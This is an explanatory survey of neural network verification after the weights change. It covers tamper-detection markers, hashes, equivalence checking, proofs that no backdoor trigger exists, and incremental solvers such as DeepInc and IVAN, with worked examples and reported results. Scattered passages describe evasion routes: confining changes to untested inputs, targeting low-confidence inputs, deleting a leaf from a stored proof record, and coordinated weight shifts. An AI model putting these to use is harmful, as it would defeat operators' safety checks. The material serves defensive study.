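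They tried all four on three classifiers of handwritten digits, using 100 markers each time. The changes to the networks included quantisation, fine-tuning, setting small weights to zero and embedding a watermark. Fewer than 2 per cent of the random test images changed label, and some quantised networks went undetected. BADV did best on average, and 79 per cent of its markers changed label after one network's small weights were set to zero. On a classifier with a planted backdoor, about 45 per cent of the GRID markers changed label, compared with 5 per cent of the random test images. Results were similar on five larger image models, the biggest with 144 million parameters, where WGHT's markers changed label up to 15 times as often as random images did.

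The markers missed very small changes. When the researchers zeroed only the weights below 0.004 in one digit classifier, its accuracy shifted by 0.02 percentage points and no marker detected the change. With a cut-off of 0.003, they found no test image whose label had changed. Since the owner sees only labels, the rescaled version of the small network would also go unnoticed, though it is harmless. A more serious gap is that the markers are a finite sample, so an attacker who managed to confine a change to inputs with a particular pattern would probably go undetected.

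### Does a hash make verification unnecessary?

If a hash detects every change, verifying a modified network may seem unnecessary. As long as the hash matches, the original proof still applies. When it does not, the operator can reinstall the original file without finding out what the altered one would have done.

This argument is largely right for a network that nobody should be changing. A hash takes less computation than a proof and is more sensitive. It detects the change to a = −1, for example, even though the changed network still satisfies the specification. An operator who relied on verification alone to detect tampering would miss every change that satisfies the specification.

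The argument fails when the change is authorised or unexplained. Quantisation, fine-tuning and repairs all produce a new hash, and the mismatch looks the same whether a has become 1.2 or 1.6. A signature on the new file shows that the holder of the key approved it, but that person may have made a mistake, or an attacker may have stolen the key or tampered with the network before it was signed. Restoring the original also doesn't show what happened in the meantime. If an aircraft flew for a month with altered weights, its operator will want to know whether the network could have advised "clear of conflict" with an intruder dead ahead, and finding out requires analysing the altered network.

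### When two networks count as equivalent

Comparing the functions that two networks compute falls between comparing their bytes and checking a specification. The strictest standard is *exact equivalence*, which requires both networks to give the same output for every input in X. The rescaled small network meets this standard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short proof that deciding exact equivalence for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Proving that a network meets an ordinary specification is also co-NP-complete, because the complementary problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

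Authorised changes almost never leave the function exactly the same, so *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) uses looser standards. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on X if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in X. Setting a = 1.2 gives a network that is 0.2-equivalent to the original, since the outputs differ by 0.2·ReLU(x). With a = −1 they differ by 2·ReLU(x), so the networks are not ε-equivalent for any ε below 2, and the comparison detects the change that the check against the specification missed.

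For classifiers, the label usually matters more than the scores. Two networks are *Top-1 equivalent* on X if they give the highest score to the same class for every input in X. Top-1 equivalence doesn't imply that the scores are close, and close scores don't imply Top-1 equivalence. Suppose the original gives two classes scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the modified network gives them 0.97 and 0.98. No score has moved by more than 0.03, but the label has changed. If the modified network instead doubles every score, the scores change a lot but the label stays the same. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking Top-1 equivalence is co-NP-complete as well, so in the worst case it is no easier than the others.

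### Bounding the difference directly

If a verifier bounds each network's output separately and subtracts, the bounds on the difference are too wide, because the calculation ignores that both networks receive the same x. With a = 1.2, the modified output lies between 0 and 1.2 and the original output between 0 and 1. These ranges alone allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1.2, but the actual difference lies between 0 and 0.2.

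*Differential verification* instead carries a bound on the difference from layer to layer. Let u and v be the lists of values that enter a layer in the original and the modified network, and let W₁, B₁ and W₂, B₂ be the weights and biases of that layer. Then

(W₁u + B₁) − (W₂v + B₂) = W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v + (B₁ − B₂).

The term W₁(u − v) is the difference inherited from earlier layers, and the other two terms come from changes made in this layer. In the small network with a = 1.2, the hidden layers are identical, so the inherited difference is zero. The output layer contributes (1 − 1.2)·ReLU(x), which lies between −0.2 and 0. This bound is exact, and the verifier does not have to split anything to find it.

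A ReLU complicates this because each of the two corresponding neurons can be active, inactive or uncertain, which makes nine cases. In six of them, the verifier can build the difference from expressions it already has. In the other three, where at least one neuron is uncertain and neither is inactive, it has to approximate. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, stores each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that range from −1 to 1, called a *zonotope*. It keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. All three share the variables that describe the input, so terms from the same input can cancel.

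In the rescaled network, the first hidden neuron receives 2x instead of x, so the hidden layers differ even though the outputs agree. Over the whole range of x, VeryDiff's rules can only place the output difference between −0.5 and 1. Splitting the range at x = 0 solves this, because the terms then cancel and each half gives exactly zero. The method works best when most weights stay close to their old values and each neuron keeps its place. Shuffling the neurons of a large network would make the layer-by-layer differences very large without changing the network's function.

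Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks and their pruned versions, some of which had been trained further after pruning. On collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, and its median speed was 15 times higher on the cases both solved. On digit classifiers, it proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175. It found fewer violations there, 62 against 110, probably because α,β-CROWN starts with a good search for counterexamples. VeryDiff splits only the input range, so it is not guaranteed to finish, and the researchers expect its advantage to shrink the more the two networks' weights differ.

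Tracking the difference did not help VeryDiff verify Top-1 equivalence and even slowed it down. Suppose the original network scores class A at least as high as class B, and the verifier has established that the modification can shrink A's lead by at most 0.2. A's lead in the modified network could then be as low as −0.2, so the label might change. The bound on the difference is useful only if A started with a lead of 0.2 or more.

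Teuber and colleagues therefore demand the same label only where the original is confident. Classifiers commonly turn their scores into confidences that sum to 1 with the *softmax* function, which makes each confidence proportional to e raised to the score. If one class has a confidence of at least δ, its score must exceed every other score by at least

ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 this lead is about 2.2, so any modification that provably shrinks it by less than 2.2 preserves the label. The researchers call this property *δ-Top-1 equivalence*. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved it in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. On the cases that both solved, VeryDiff's median speed-up was more than 300-fold. These guarantees cover much larger input ranges than the small boxes around single images that earlier work used. They do not cover inputs on which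 the original network was unsure, and an attacker might well choose those.

An equivalence proof, like a hash, needs a trusted original. A perfectly equivalent network also has all the original's flaws, including any dangerous blind spots.

### What a specification can catch

Checking a specification needs only the modified network and a statement of what the network must do. Which tampering the check catches depends on that statement. If the small network's outputs also had to be at least 0, a = −1 would fail because the output at x = 1 is −1, but a = 1.2 would still pass.

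Safety specifications, such as those for ACAS Xu, rule out particular outputs in particular situations. An attacker who makes the network advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead will violate one of them, but changing a correct right-turn recommendation to a left turn may not violate any.

A local robustness check catches tampering that changes the label of a chosen image or of any image in the box around it. The verifier has to take the required label from the original network or from a human. If it takes the label from the modified network, it only tests whether all the images in the box get the same label, and a network that gives them all the same wrong label will pass.

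Other specifications compare two runs of the same network. Wurm analyses *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's recorded sex, never changes the label. He also covers *monotonicity*, which in credit scoring means that the risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Checking either property is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Existing verifiers can do it, but someone must first write software that sets up two linked copies of the network. In the small example, the original network gives the same output for x and −x. The networks with a = 1.2, a = 1.6 and a = −1 would violate a specification requiring this symmetry, but the rescaled network would satisfy it.

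### Proving that there is no backdoor

Local robustness is weak evidence that a network has no backdoor, because it covers only small changes to one particular image, while a backdoor's *trigger* is a single change that works on nearly every image. A specification that rules out triggers applies whether the backdoor came from poisoned training data or edited weights, because it concerns only the finished network.

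In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues showed how to look for triggers with existing verifiers. Their algorithm takes one image, lets the pixels in a small square vary, and has a solver search for values that produce a given target label. It then tries the same square on the other images. If too few get the target label, it excludes those pixel values and calls the solver again. An attack counts as successful if it misses at most k images, so finding k + 1 images for which no trigger exists proves that the network is clean. On digit classifiers that the researchers had poisoned, the triggers they found worked on between 40 and 97 per cent of images, including on larger networks that they had not searched. The published algorithm records the same result when a search times out as when the solver has shown that no trigger exists, so a "clean" verdict is a proof only if no search timed out.

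In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) try to show that no trigger of a given size reaches a given success rate, such as 90 per cent. They define a trigger as a small patch that replaces the same part of every image, and its success rate as the probability that the network gives an image containing the patch the attacker's target label.

To do this, they repeatedly draw a few images at random and try to prove that no single patch fools the network on all of them. The verifier lets the pixels under the patch take any value, fixes the rest of each image, and derives linear inequalities that any successful patch must satisfy. Because the patch is the same on every image, a solver can check whether any one set of pixel values satisfies the inequalities for all of them. If the solver returns UNSAT for every position of the patch, no patch fools the network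 on every image in the draw.

A statistical test extends the result beyond the images drawn. If a patch had a success rate of 90 per cent, it would fool the network on all five images in a random draw with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. At most about 41 per cent of draws could then have no patch that works on all five images. If the verifier proves that clearly more than 41 per cent of the draws have no such patch, a patch with a 90 per cent success rate very probably does not exist. In one example, with the test's error rates set at 1 per cent, between 95 and 188 draws were enough for each target label.

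Pham and Sun first tested the proof step alone on 51 networks with ten target labels each, looking for patches of 3 by 3 pixels. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no patch fooled the network on every selected image. They ran the full method on only six small networks because it can take hours. With five images per draw and a 90 per cent success rate, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. It also found two patches with success rates of at least 80 per cent on another of the six, which nobody had backdoored. Networks can therefore acquire a working trigger by accident, so finding one does not prove tampering.

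A positive result from this method rules out, with a small stated chance of error, patches of the chosen size that often succeed on images like those in the test set. It does not rule out triggers that succeed less often or that vary from image to image. Using a larger square can cover a patch of unknown shape, but makes the proof more likely to be inconclusive.

### Why finding a trigger is harder than certifying robustness

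A simple way to settle the question would be to use a robustness verifier to check whether each possible trigger works on every input. But a 3 by 3 greyscale patch with 256 values per pixel allows 256⁹ triggers, or about 5 × 10²¹. A cleverer method might need only a reasonable number of calls to the verifier.

Wurm's preprint of September 2026 gives strong reason to think that none can. He considers triggers whose pixels come from a finite list of values, as in real digital images, and asks whether some trigger forces the target label on every input in a given set. This problem is *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a y such that, for every x, …?", whereas certifying robustness involves only the "for every x" part. Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of problem classes in which each level alternates once more between "there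 is" and "for every".

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network, much as Katz and colleagues did with 3-SAT. The puzzle has m clauses and two groups of true-or-false variables. Its answer is yes if some choice of values for the first group leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, whatever the values of the second. In Wurm's network, the trigger's pixels represent the first group and the remaining inputs represent the second. One output counts the satisfied clauses, and the other, for the target label, is always m − ½, so the network outputs the target label exactly when at least one clause is unsatisfied. A trigger that works on every input therefore exists if and only if the puzzle's answer is yes.

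If a method could always decide whether a trigger exists, and the number of calls it made to a robustness verifier grew only polynomially with the size of the network, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level. Most complexity theorists consider that very unlikely. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out methods that work on many real networks, or that sometimes return "unknown", as Pham and Sun's does.

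The proof depends on pixels taking values from a finite list. If a pixel can take any real value, setting it to ½ in Wurm's network makes a variable and its negation both false, which no assignment in the puzzle allows. Wurm suggests that this might also explain why detection tools that search over continuous pixel values sometimes report triggers in clean networks. Whether the real-valued problem is equally hard is still open.

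A cryptographic result from 2022 limits detection in a different way. Wurm reports that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. Their theorem rules out any efficient detector for networks built this way, while Wurm's rules out a complete method that needs only a modest number of robustness checks on every network. Neither theorem implies the other, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy instances, and one undetectable construction does not determine the general problem's complexity class.

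These limits apply to someone who has only the suspect network. An operator who holds a trusted hash of the original can tell immediately that a backdoored file has replaced it, however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. The hash doesn't help if the network already contained the backdoor when the developer recorded the hash.

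## Rechecking a modified network with a constraint solver

After a small change to a verified network, most steps of the original proof probably still work, so an operator could reuse them instead of verifying the modified network from scratch. Yang and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2023. They start from the solver's record of its search on the original network f, with inputs X and allowed outputs P, and ask whether the modified network f′ meets the same specification. This is the *incremental verification problem*. In their version, f′ has the same layers, neurons and connections as f and differs only in its weights and biases. Such changes can come from repairs and attacks, but Yang and colleagues also point to a style of verification that starts with a simplified network and adds detail whenever the simplification produces a spurious counterexample, so the verifier has to check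 a series of similar networks.

The record is a search tree built by ReLU splitting, so each leaf stands for a combination of ReLU states. At an *UNSAT leaf*, the solver proved that no counterexample has those states, and at a *SAT leaf*, it found one. The search stops at the first counterexample, so a tree has at most one SAT leaf, and a tree with a SAT leaf may also have *unexplored leaves* that the solver never reached.

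### Why learned clauses do not carry over

Solvers for true-or-false problems such as 3-SAT have reused work between similar problems since the 1990s. While searching, many of them learn *clauses*, short statements that every solution must satisfy. When engineers check a circuit over more and more time steps, for example, each new problem adds some constraints and leaves the others unchanged. Any clause that follows from the unchanged constraints is still true, so the solver can keep it.

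If someone shifts every weight of a network by 0.1 per cent, every constraint that contains a weight changes slightly. Yang and colleagues concluded that clause reuse does not suit this setting.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, proved a condition under which reuse is safe. Their solver records a *conflict* whenever it shows that some combination of ReLU states contains no counterexample. The conflict remains valid for a second problem if the network is the same and both X and the set of forbidden outputs are the same or smaller. Any counterexample to the narrower problem with those ReLU states would also be a counterexample to the wider one, which the solver has already ruled out. Reusing conflicts made their solver 1.35 times as fast at finding how far a digit classifier stays robust, and 1.92 times as fast on a set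 of spacecraft-docking problems in which it repeatedly split the input range.

The network g(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) shows how recorded conflicts can become invalid when the weights change. With a = b = 1 and outputs required to stay below 1.5, the solver finds no counterexample with the first ReLU either active or inactive, and it records a conflict for each case. Together the two conflicts rule out every input, so a solver that reused them after a changed would return UNSAT without doing any arithmetic. That answer would be correct for a = 1.2 but wrong for a = 1.6.

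Clause learning has improved since 2023, when Yang and colleagues considered it immature in network verifiers. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Wu, Katz and colleagues, 2025) derives clauses from UNSAT proofs and reports running two to three times as fast as a similar approach. These clauses still depend on the weights of the network they were derived from, so a solver checking a modified network can use the old record to guide its search but has to redo the arithmetic.

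### How Reluplex searches

Yang and colleagues built their method on Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, and implemented it in Marabou, an optimised successor. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a later version. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints (the weighted sums and bounds), and handles a ReLU only when those values violate it. This often lets it ignore many of the ReLUs.

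The linear part comes from the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programming. The solver keeps a *tableau*, a list of equations that each express one *basic* variable in terms of *non-basic* variables. It can change a non-basic variable directly and then use the equations to update the basic ones. To change a basic variable directly, it must first *pivot*, making that variable non-basic and a non-basic variable basic. It does this by solving the basic variable's equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the other equations.

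In the small network, write p for the value of ReLU(x), q for that of ReLU(−x), and y for the output. The solver looks for a counterexample, so it requires y ≥ 1.5, along with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and values of p and q between 0 and 1. The search could start as follows. (The real solver also has a variable for −x and several auxiliary variables.)

| Step | Equation | x | p | q | y | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
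| Start at zero | y = p + q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Pivot, then set y to 1.5 | p = y − q | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | p is above 1 |
| Pivot, then set p to 1 | q = y − p | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | p should be ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Set x to 1 | q = y − p | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | q should be ReLU(−1) = 0 |

After the third row, the numbers satisfy every linear constraint but not the ReLUs. Changing x repairs the first ReLU but not the second. Reducing q to 0 would push y down to 1 or p up to 1.5, which would return the solver to its starting point. After a set number of these attempts, the solver splits on an uncertain ReLU and searches each case separately.

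A branch ends in UNSAT when a single equation contradicts the bounds. Suppose the tableau contains

x_i = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_n x_n,

and each x_j lies between l_j and u_j. The right-hand side is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient takes its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient takes its lower bound. If this largest value is still below l_i, the equation cannot hold and the branch contains no counterexample. The same is true if the smallest possible value is above u_i.

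In the small network, y = p + q contradicts y ≥ 1.5 only after the split, as with interval bounds. The split gives q = 0 on the branch x ≥ 0 and p = 0 on the other. A later recheck of the branch x ≥ 0 needs only the state of the ReLU and the equation that produced the contradiction.

### How DeepInc reuses the record

DeepInc, the solver by Yang and colleagues, first computes new bounds for every neuron of the modified network. It uses DeepPoly, a fast method that bounds each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons. If these bounds prove the specification, DeepInc returns UNSAT without using the record.

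Otherwise, DeepInc removes branches of the old tree that have become impossible. For instance, if a changed bias keeps a neuron active for every input in X, no input belongs to the branch where that neuron is inactive, so DeepInc deletes that branch and everything below it.

If the original network violated the specification, the tree has a SAT leaf. DeepInc searches that leaf first, since a slightly modified network often has a counterexample with the same ReLU states. If it finds none there, it searches the unexplored leaves in order of their distance from the SAT leaf, which is the number of conditions that appear on only one of the two leaves' paths. Two leaves that differ only in the state of one neuron are at distance 2, because each path has a condition that the other lacks. DeepInc searches the old UNSAT leaves last, since Yang and colleagues consider them the least likely to contain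 a new counterexample.

At each UNSAT leaf, DeepInc tests whether the old proof still works. It combines the modified network's equations, the leaf's conditions and the requirement that the output violate P, and replaces each ReLU that is still uncertain with its triangle relaxation. If linear programming shows that no values satisfy all of these constraints, the leaf is UNSAT again. Otherwise, DeepInc solves the new equations for the same basic variables as before to get the modified network's counterpart of the equation that gave the old contradiction. It then uses linear programming to tighten the bounds of the variables in this new equation and checks for a contradiction. If there is none, it runs the full Reluplex search on that leaf.

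In the small network, the equation for the branch x ≥ 0 is y = a·p + b·q, with p between 0 and 1 and q = 0. Rechecking it for a new value of a takes one multiplication.

| New a | Largest value of a·p + b·q | Contradiction with y ≥ 1.5? | Result on this leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | yes | UNSAT, by the old argument |
| −1 | 0 | yes | UNSAT, by the old argument |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | no | full search finds x = 1 |
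| 1.6 | 1.6 | no | full search finds an x of 0.9375 or more |

Yang and colleagues also describe some shortcuts and used two of them in their experiments. The first tightens the bounds of the network's inputs by linear programming and then reruns DeepPoly, instead of solving two linear programs for every variable in the old equation. For a network with five inputs, this shortcut needs ten linear programs per leaf. The second skips reconstructing the old basic variables, because reconstructing them rarely helped in tests. So the version they measured reused the old list of cases, and the order in which to visit them, more than the old algebra. Ugare and colleagues similarly found that starting Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, from the results of an earlier run did not significantly speed it up on modified networks. Their own verifier, IVAN, reuses the search tree.

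### A two-input example

Yang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden neurons receive

z₁ = 0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1 and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂,

and its output is y = 0.4·ReLU(z₁) + 0.6·ReLU(z₂). The specification requires y < 0.3. The original network violates it clearly, with an output of 1.28 at (1, −1), but the solver does not happen to try that input.

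Reluplex first reaches an assignment in which z₂ is 0 while the variable for ReLU(z₂) is 0.233. Correcting this leads back to an assignment already tried, so the solver splits on z₂. With z₂ inactive, the true maximum output is 0.16, but DeepPoly's upper bound is 0.32, just too high to rule out a counterexample. The solver splits again, on z₁, and linear programming shows that neither case contains a counterexample. It then moves to the case with z₂ active, splits on z₁, and finds a counterexample at (0.675, 0.05), where y is exactly 0.3. The only unexplored leaf contains (1, −1).

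| ReLU(z₂) | ReLU(z₁) | Original network | Mildly modified | Strongly modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | UNSAT | not visited | UNSAT, visited after the two cases below |
| inactive | active | UNSAT | not visited | UNSAT, visited after the two cases below |
| active | inactive | SAT | SAT, visited first | UNSAT, visited first |
| active | active | unexplored | not visited | UNSAT, visited second |

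For the mildly modified network, DeepInc goes directly to the old SAT leaf, reuses its pair of ReLU states, and finds a counterexample at (0.714, 0.204) after one pivot. The original network outputs only about 0.245 at this input, so the point was not a counterexample before.

The strongly modified network has no counterexample in the old SAT leaf, and a full search of the unexplored leaf finds none either. DeepInc then returns to the two UNSAT leaves. After it tightens the bounds, the old equation gives a contradiction in each leaf, so DeepInc returns UNSAT, meaning that the modified network satisfies a specification the original violated. Starting from the old SAT leaf did not shorten the search, because DeepInc had to search that leaf completely.

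### Soundness and completeness

Yang and colleagues prove that DeepInc returns UNSAT if and only if the modified network meets its specification, by showing that it gives the right answer for every leaf. At an UNSAT leaf, the linear program and the bound check use relaxations that include everything the modified network can do, so a contradiction in the relaxation rules out a real counterexample. When these quick checks fail, DeepInc runs Reluplex, which is sound and complete, on the leaf. It also runs Reluplex on the old SAT leaf and the unexplored leaves.

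Proving the specification on each leaf proves it for all of X only if the leaves together cover every input in X. They do, because the solver builds the tree by splitting cases into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 for some neuron's input z, and every number satisfies at least one of these conditions, whatever the weights are. For example, suppose someone changes the bias of the small network's first hidden neuron to −0.1, so that it computes ReLU(x − 0.1). The split on this neuron moves from x = 0 to x = 0.1, but the two cases still cover the whole range. Deleting impossible branches preserves this coverage, because DeepPoly's bounds are sound and so no input in X can reach a deleted branch.

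This proof does not use the old answers. If the record wrongly listed a leaf as UNSAT, DeepInc would recheck it anyway, so the mistake would only make the check slower. But if a leaf were missing, DeepInc would never examine the inputs that belong there, so someone who can edit the stored record could hide a counterexample by deleting the leaf that contains it.

### Speed on ACAS Xu

To measure the benefit, Yang and colleagues picked five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks at random. They used three local robustness specifications and four of the safety specifications by Katz and colleagues, including the one against advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. In some tests, they changed every weight to a random value within 0.1, 1, 3 or 5 per cent of its original value. In others, they randomly changed only 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the weights, by up to 1, 3 or 5 per cent. Marabou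 verified each modified network from scratch, while DeepInc used Marabou's record of verifying the original. Both had 20,000 seconds per problem.

DeepInc was faster in 81 per cent of the cases, and Marabou took 2.003 times as long in total. Both timed out once, on the same problem. DeepInc was more than 100 times as fast in 11 cases, all with safety specifications. The two solvers were fairly close in speed on local robustness.

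The paper's abstract and results section disagree about when DeepInc gains the most speed. According to the abstract, the largest gains occur when the specification holds both before and after the change, which makes DeepInc outstanding at searching for counterexamples, but a specification that holds has no counterexamples. The results section gives an acceleration of 61 per cent for UNSAT cases, where the specification holds, and 4,101 per cent for SAT cases, where it fails. If these percentages work like the overall one, where a factor of 2.003 counts as 100 per cent, DeepInc was about 1.6 times as fast in UNSAT cases and about 42 times as fast in SAT cases. "Holds" in the abstract is probably a mistake for "fails". A later journal article, *Incremental Verification for Neural Network* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. It reports that DeepInc was significantly faster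 even than the leading verifier α,β-CROWN on networks that violated the specification both before and after the change.

When every weight changed, DeepInc reconfirmed most of the old UNSAT leaves without a full search, and the size of the change made little difference. It reconfirmed 89.0 per cent for changes of up to 0.1 per cent and 85.8 per cent for changes of up to 5 per cent. When only some weights changed, the figure was 88.5 per cent. If the reconfirmed leaves had taken no time and the rest had been of average difficulty, DeepInc would have been seven to nine times as fast on UNSAT cases, but it was only 1.6 times as fast. Either the rechecks take up much of the time saved or the leaves that fail them are harder than average. Yang and colleagues do not separate these two effects.

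Yang and colleagues examined the cases in which DeepInc was slower. Where the answer was SAT, every counterexample lay outside the old SAT leaf, so DeepInc's search of that leaf was wasted. In the SAT cases where it was faster, more than 90 per cent of the counterexamples lay inside that leaf. The explanation they give for the slower UNSAT cases, a lower share of reconfirmed leaves, is weaker. That share fell from 89 to 66 per cent for changes of up to 3 per cent, but by only about 1 to 5 percentage points in the other four groups, which hardly seems enough to make DeepInc slower.

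### Repair as a deliberate change

In these experiments, the modified network always got the same verdict as the original. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if changes of up to 5 per cent leave verdicts unchanged, a repair within that limit should fix one violated specification without breaking others. They added such a limit to ART, an existing repair method that trains a network towards meeting a specification, and used DeepInc to check the result. On five ACAS Xu networks that violated one specification, ART repaired all five without a limit, three with a 5 per cent limit, two with a 3 per cent limit and none with a 1 per cent limit. With the 5 per cent limit, however, the networks kept an average of 76 per cent of ten local robustness specifications, compared with 68 per cent for plain ART.

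For tampering, the successful repairs matter more than the comparison with ART. Random changes of up to 5 per cent never altered a verdict, but changes that a training algorithm chose within the same limit altered three out of five, all from violation to compliance, as intended. An attacker could try to train a network from compliance to violation instead. Even with changes limited to 1 per cent, the attempted repair of one of the five networks left it violating another safety specification that the repair was supposed to preserve.

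A solver can search for such a change directly. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) reverses the usual problem by fixing the input and treating the weight changes as the unknowns. Only one layer may change, because changing several would multiply unknowns together. This restriction produces an ordinary verification problem for a new network whose inputs are the weight changes. The solver returns SAT exactly when some change of at most δ per weight produces the desired output. Repeating the query with different values of δ finds the smallest sufficient change to within a small tolerance. In the small network, with x fixed at 1 and only the output weights free to change, the smallest change that raises the output to 1.5 is 0.5, applied to a.

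Goldberger and colleagues use this to repair networks and to measure how easily someone could remove a *watermark*, a set of secret inputs with unusual answers that lets a developer recognise a stolen network. Someone with the weights could also use the method to find the smallest change to a layer that forces a wrong answer on a chosen input. Because the method works on a fixed list of inputs, a repair has to alternate between correcting the known counterexamples and verifying all of X again.

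### DeepInc as a tamper check

DeepInc's guarantee holds regardless of why or how much the weights changed. If the modified network violates its specification, DeepInc will find a counterexample, given enough time and an intact record. Only its speed depends on the change being mild, and the published experiments provide little evidence of how fast it runs on tampered networks.

A network that passed verification before deployment has no SAT leaf in its record, so the 42-fold gain, which came from networks that already violated their specification, does not apply to it. If the network is still safe after the change, the relevant figure is the 1.6-fold gain. No verdict changed in the experiments, so a program that repeated the old verdict without checking the modified network would always have been right. The experiments therefore provide no figure for a verified network that an attacker has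 made unsafe.

Random changes are also a poor stand-in for an attack, because they tend to cancel out. Suppose a neuron adds up n products of equal size s, and each weight can move by up to 5 per cent. An attacker who pushes every product in the same direction moves the sum by 0.05·n·s. Independent random shifts, uniform within the same limits, typically move it by only

0.05·s·√(n/3).

The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √(3n), or about 12 when n = 50, the width of a hidden layer in ACAS Xu. The attacker can repeat this in later layers. Many attacks also fall outside the tested range. For example, flipping a weight's sign bit reverses its sign, which no change of 5 per cent or less can do.

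A successful attack must invalidate the old proof on at least one leaf, which DeepInc must then search in full. One counterexample ends the search, so the order of the leaves matters. DeepInc starts with a SAT leaf if the record has one, but for a previously safe network it has no comparable way to choose among the UNSAT leaves. Olive, a later incremental verifier, addresses this by estimating where counterexamples are likely. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Olive clearly outperforms earlier tools on problems that contain counterexamples and does about as well as IVAN on the rest.

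Incremental solving was twice as fast as Marabou in 2023, but it may not be faster than a current verifier that starts from scratch. The best tools in the 2026 competition settled each ACAS Xu instance in under two minutes, although on different hardware and partly different specifications. For networks of that size, an operator may be able to do without the record and run one of those tools on the modified network.

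DeepInc also requires each neuron in the modified network to correspond to one in the original, because a leaf's conditions refer to particular neurons. If an attacker adds a neuron, like the one that raised the small network's output to 3 at x = 1, the new ReLU does not appear in the old tree. Yang and colleagues left structural changes to future work.

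## Reusing the search tree of an earlier proof

DeepInc takes the list of cases from an old Reluplex search and redoes the arithmetic in each one. The same idea applies to any branch-and-bound verifier, because each leaves a search tree from which a later run on a modified network can start. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN to do this for branch-and-bound verifiers in general in 2023, the same year as DeepInc. IVAN also edits the old tree before reusing it, because some of the splits were unhelpful even for the original network.

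### Why old splits suit a new network

The splits in a search tree, such as "the first ReLU is active" and "the first ReLU is inactive", do not depend on the weights, so the tree applies to any network with the same neurons. The tree for the small network has a root, which the verifier could not decide, and one leaf for each sign of x. To check a modified version, the verifier can skip the root and compute interval bounds for the leaves. The table compares this with a fresh search, assuming that the verifier checks the right leaf first.

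| New a | Bound at the root | Right leaf (x ≥ 0) | Left leaf (x ≤ 0) | Bounds computed in a fresh search | Bounds computed from the stored leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | not needed | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a = 1.2, the root's bound is still too high for a proof, so a fresh search has to split the root and compute three bounds in total. Reusing the stored leaves requires only two bounds, 1.2 and 1, which are both below 1.5. With a = 1.6, the right leaf's bound is 1.6 and gives x = 1 as a candidate counterexample. The verifier runs the network on that input and gets 1.6, so it finds a counterexample after computing one bound.

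With a = −1, reusing the tree is slower than starting a fresh search. Since −ReLU(x) cannot exceed 0, the root's bound falls to 1 and a fresh search ends at once, while reuse still computes a bound for each leaf. Ugare and colleagues say an old tree usually suits a slightly changed network because bounds that were tight enough at the old leaves tend to stay tight enough, and nodes that were undecided before tend to be undecided again. In the small network with b = 1, both hold when 0.5 ≤ a < 1.5.

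If a leaf's bound is no longer tight enough and the verifier finds no real counterexample there, IVAN splits the leaf further, as an ordinary search would. A badly matched tree slows verification but does not change the answer.

Skipping the undecided nodes can save only so much. Every split adds one leaf, so a tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits and 2L − 1 nodes. A fresh search that builds the same tree computes a bound at every node, and reuse computes one at every leaf. If all bounds take equally long, reuse is faster by a factor of

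(2L − 1)/L = 2 − 1/L,

which is always less than 2. A larger gain requires a smaller tree.

### How IVAN edits the tree

IVAN expresses a specification as a margin that must not fall below zero. For the small network the margin is 1.5 − g(x), so the root has a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin and each leaf has 0.5. Write M(n) for the bound at node n. If the verifier split n on some neuron's ReLU and got the children n₊ and n₋, the *improvement* from that split is

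min(M(n₊) − M(n), M(n₋) − M(n)).

The formula takes the smaller of the two gains because the verifier has to settle both children. In the small network, the split at x = 0 raises the bound from −0.5 to 0.5 in both children, an improvement of 1. A split on a neuron that hardly affects the output would score close to 0.

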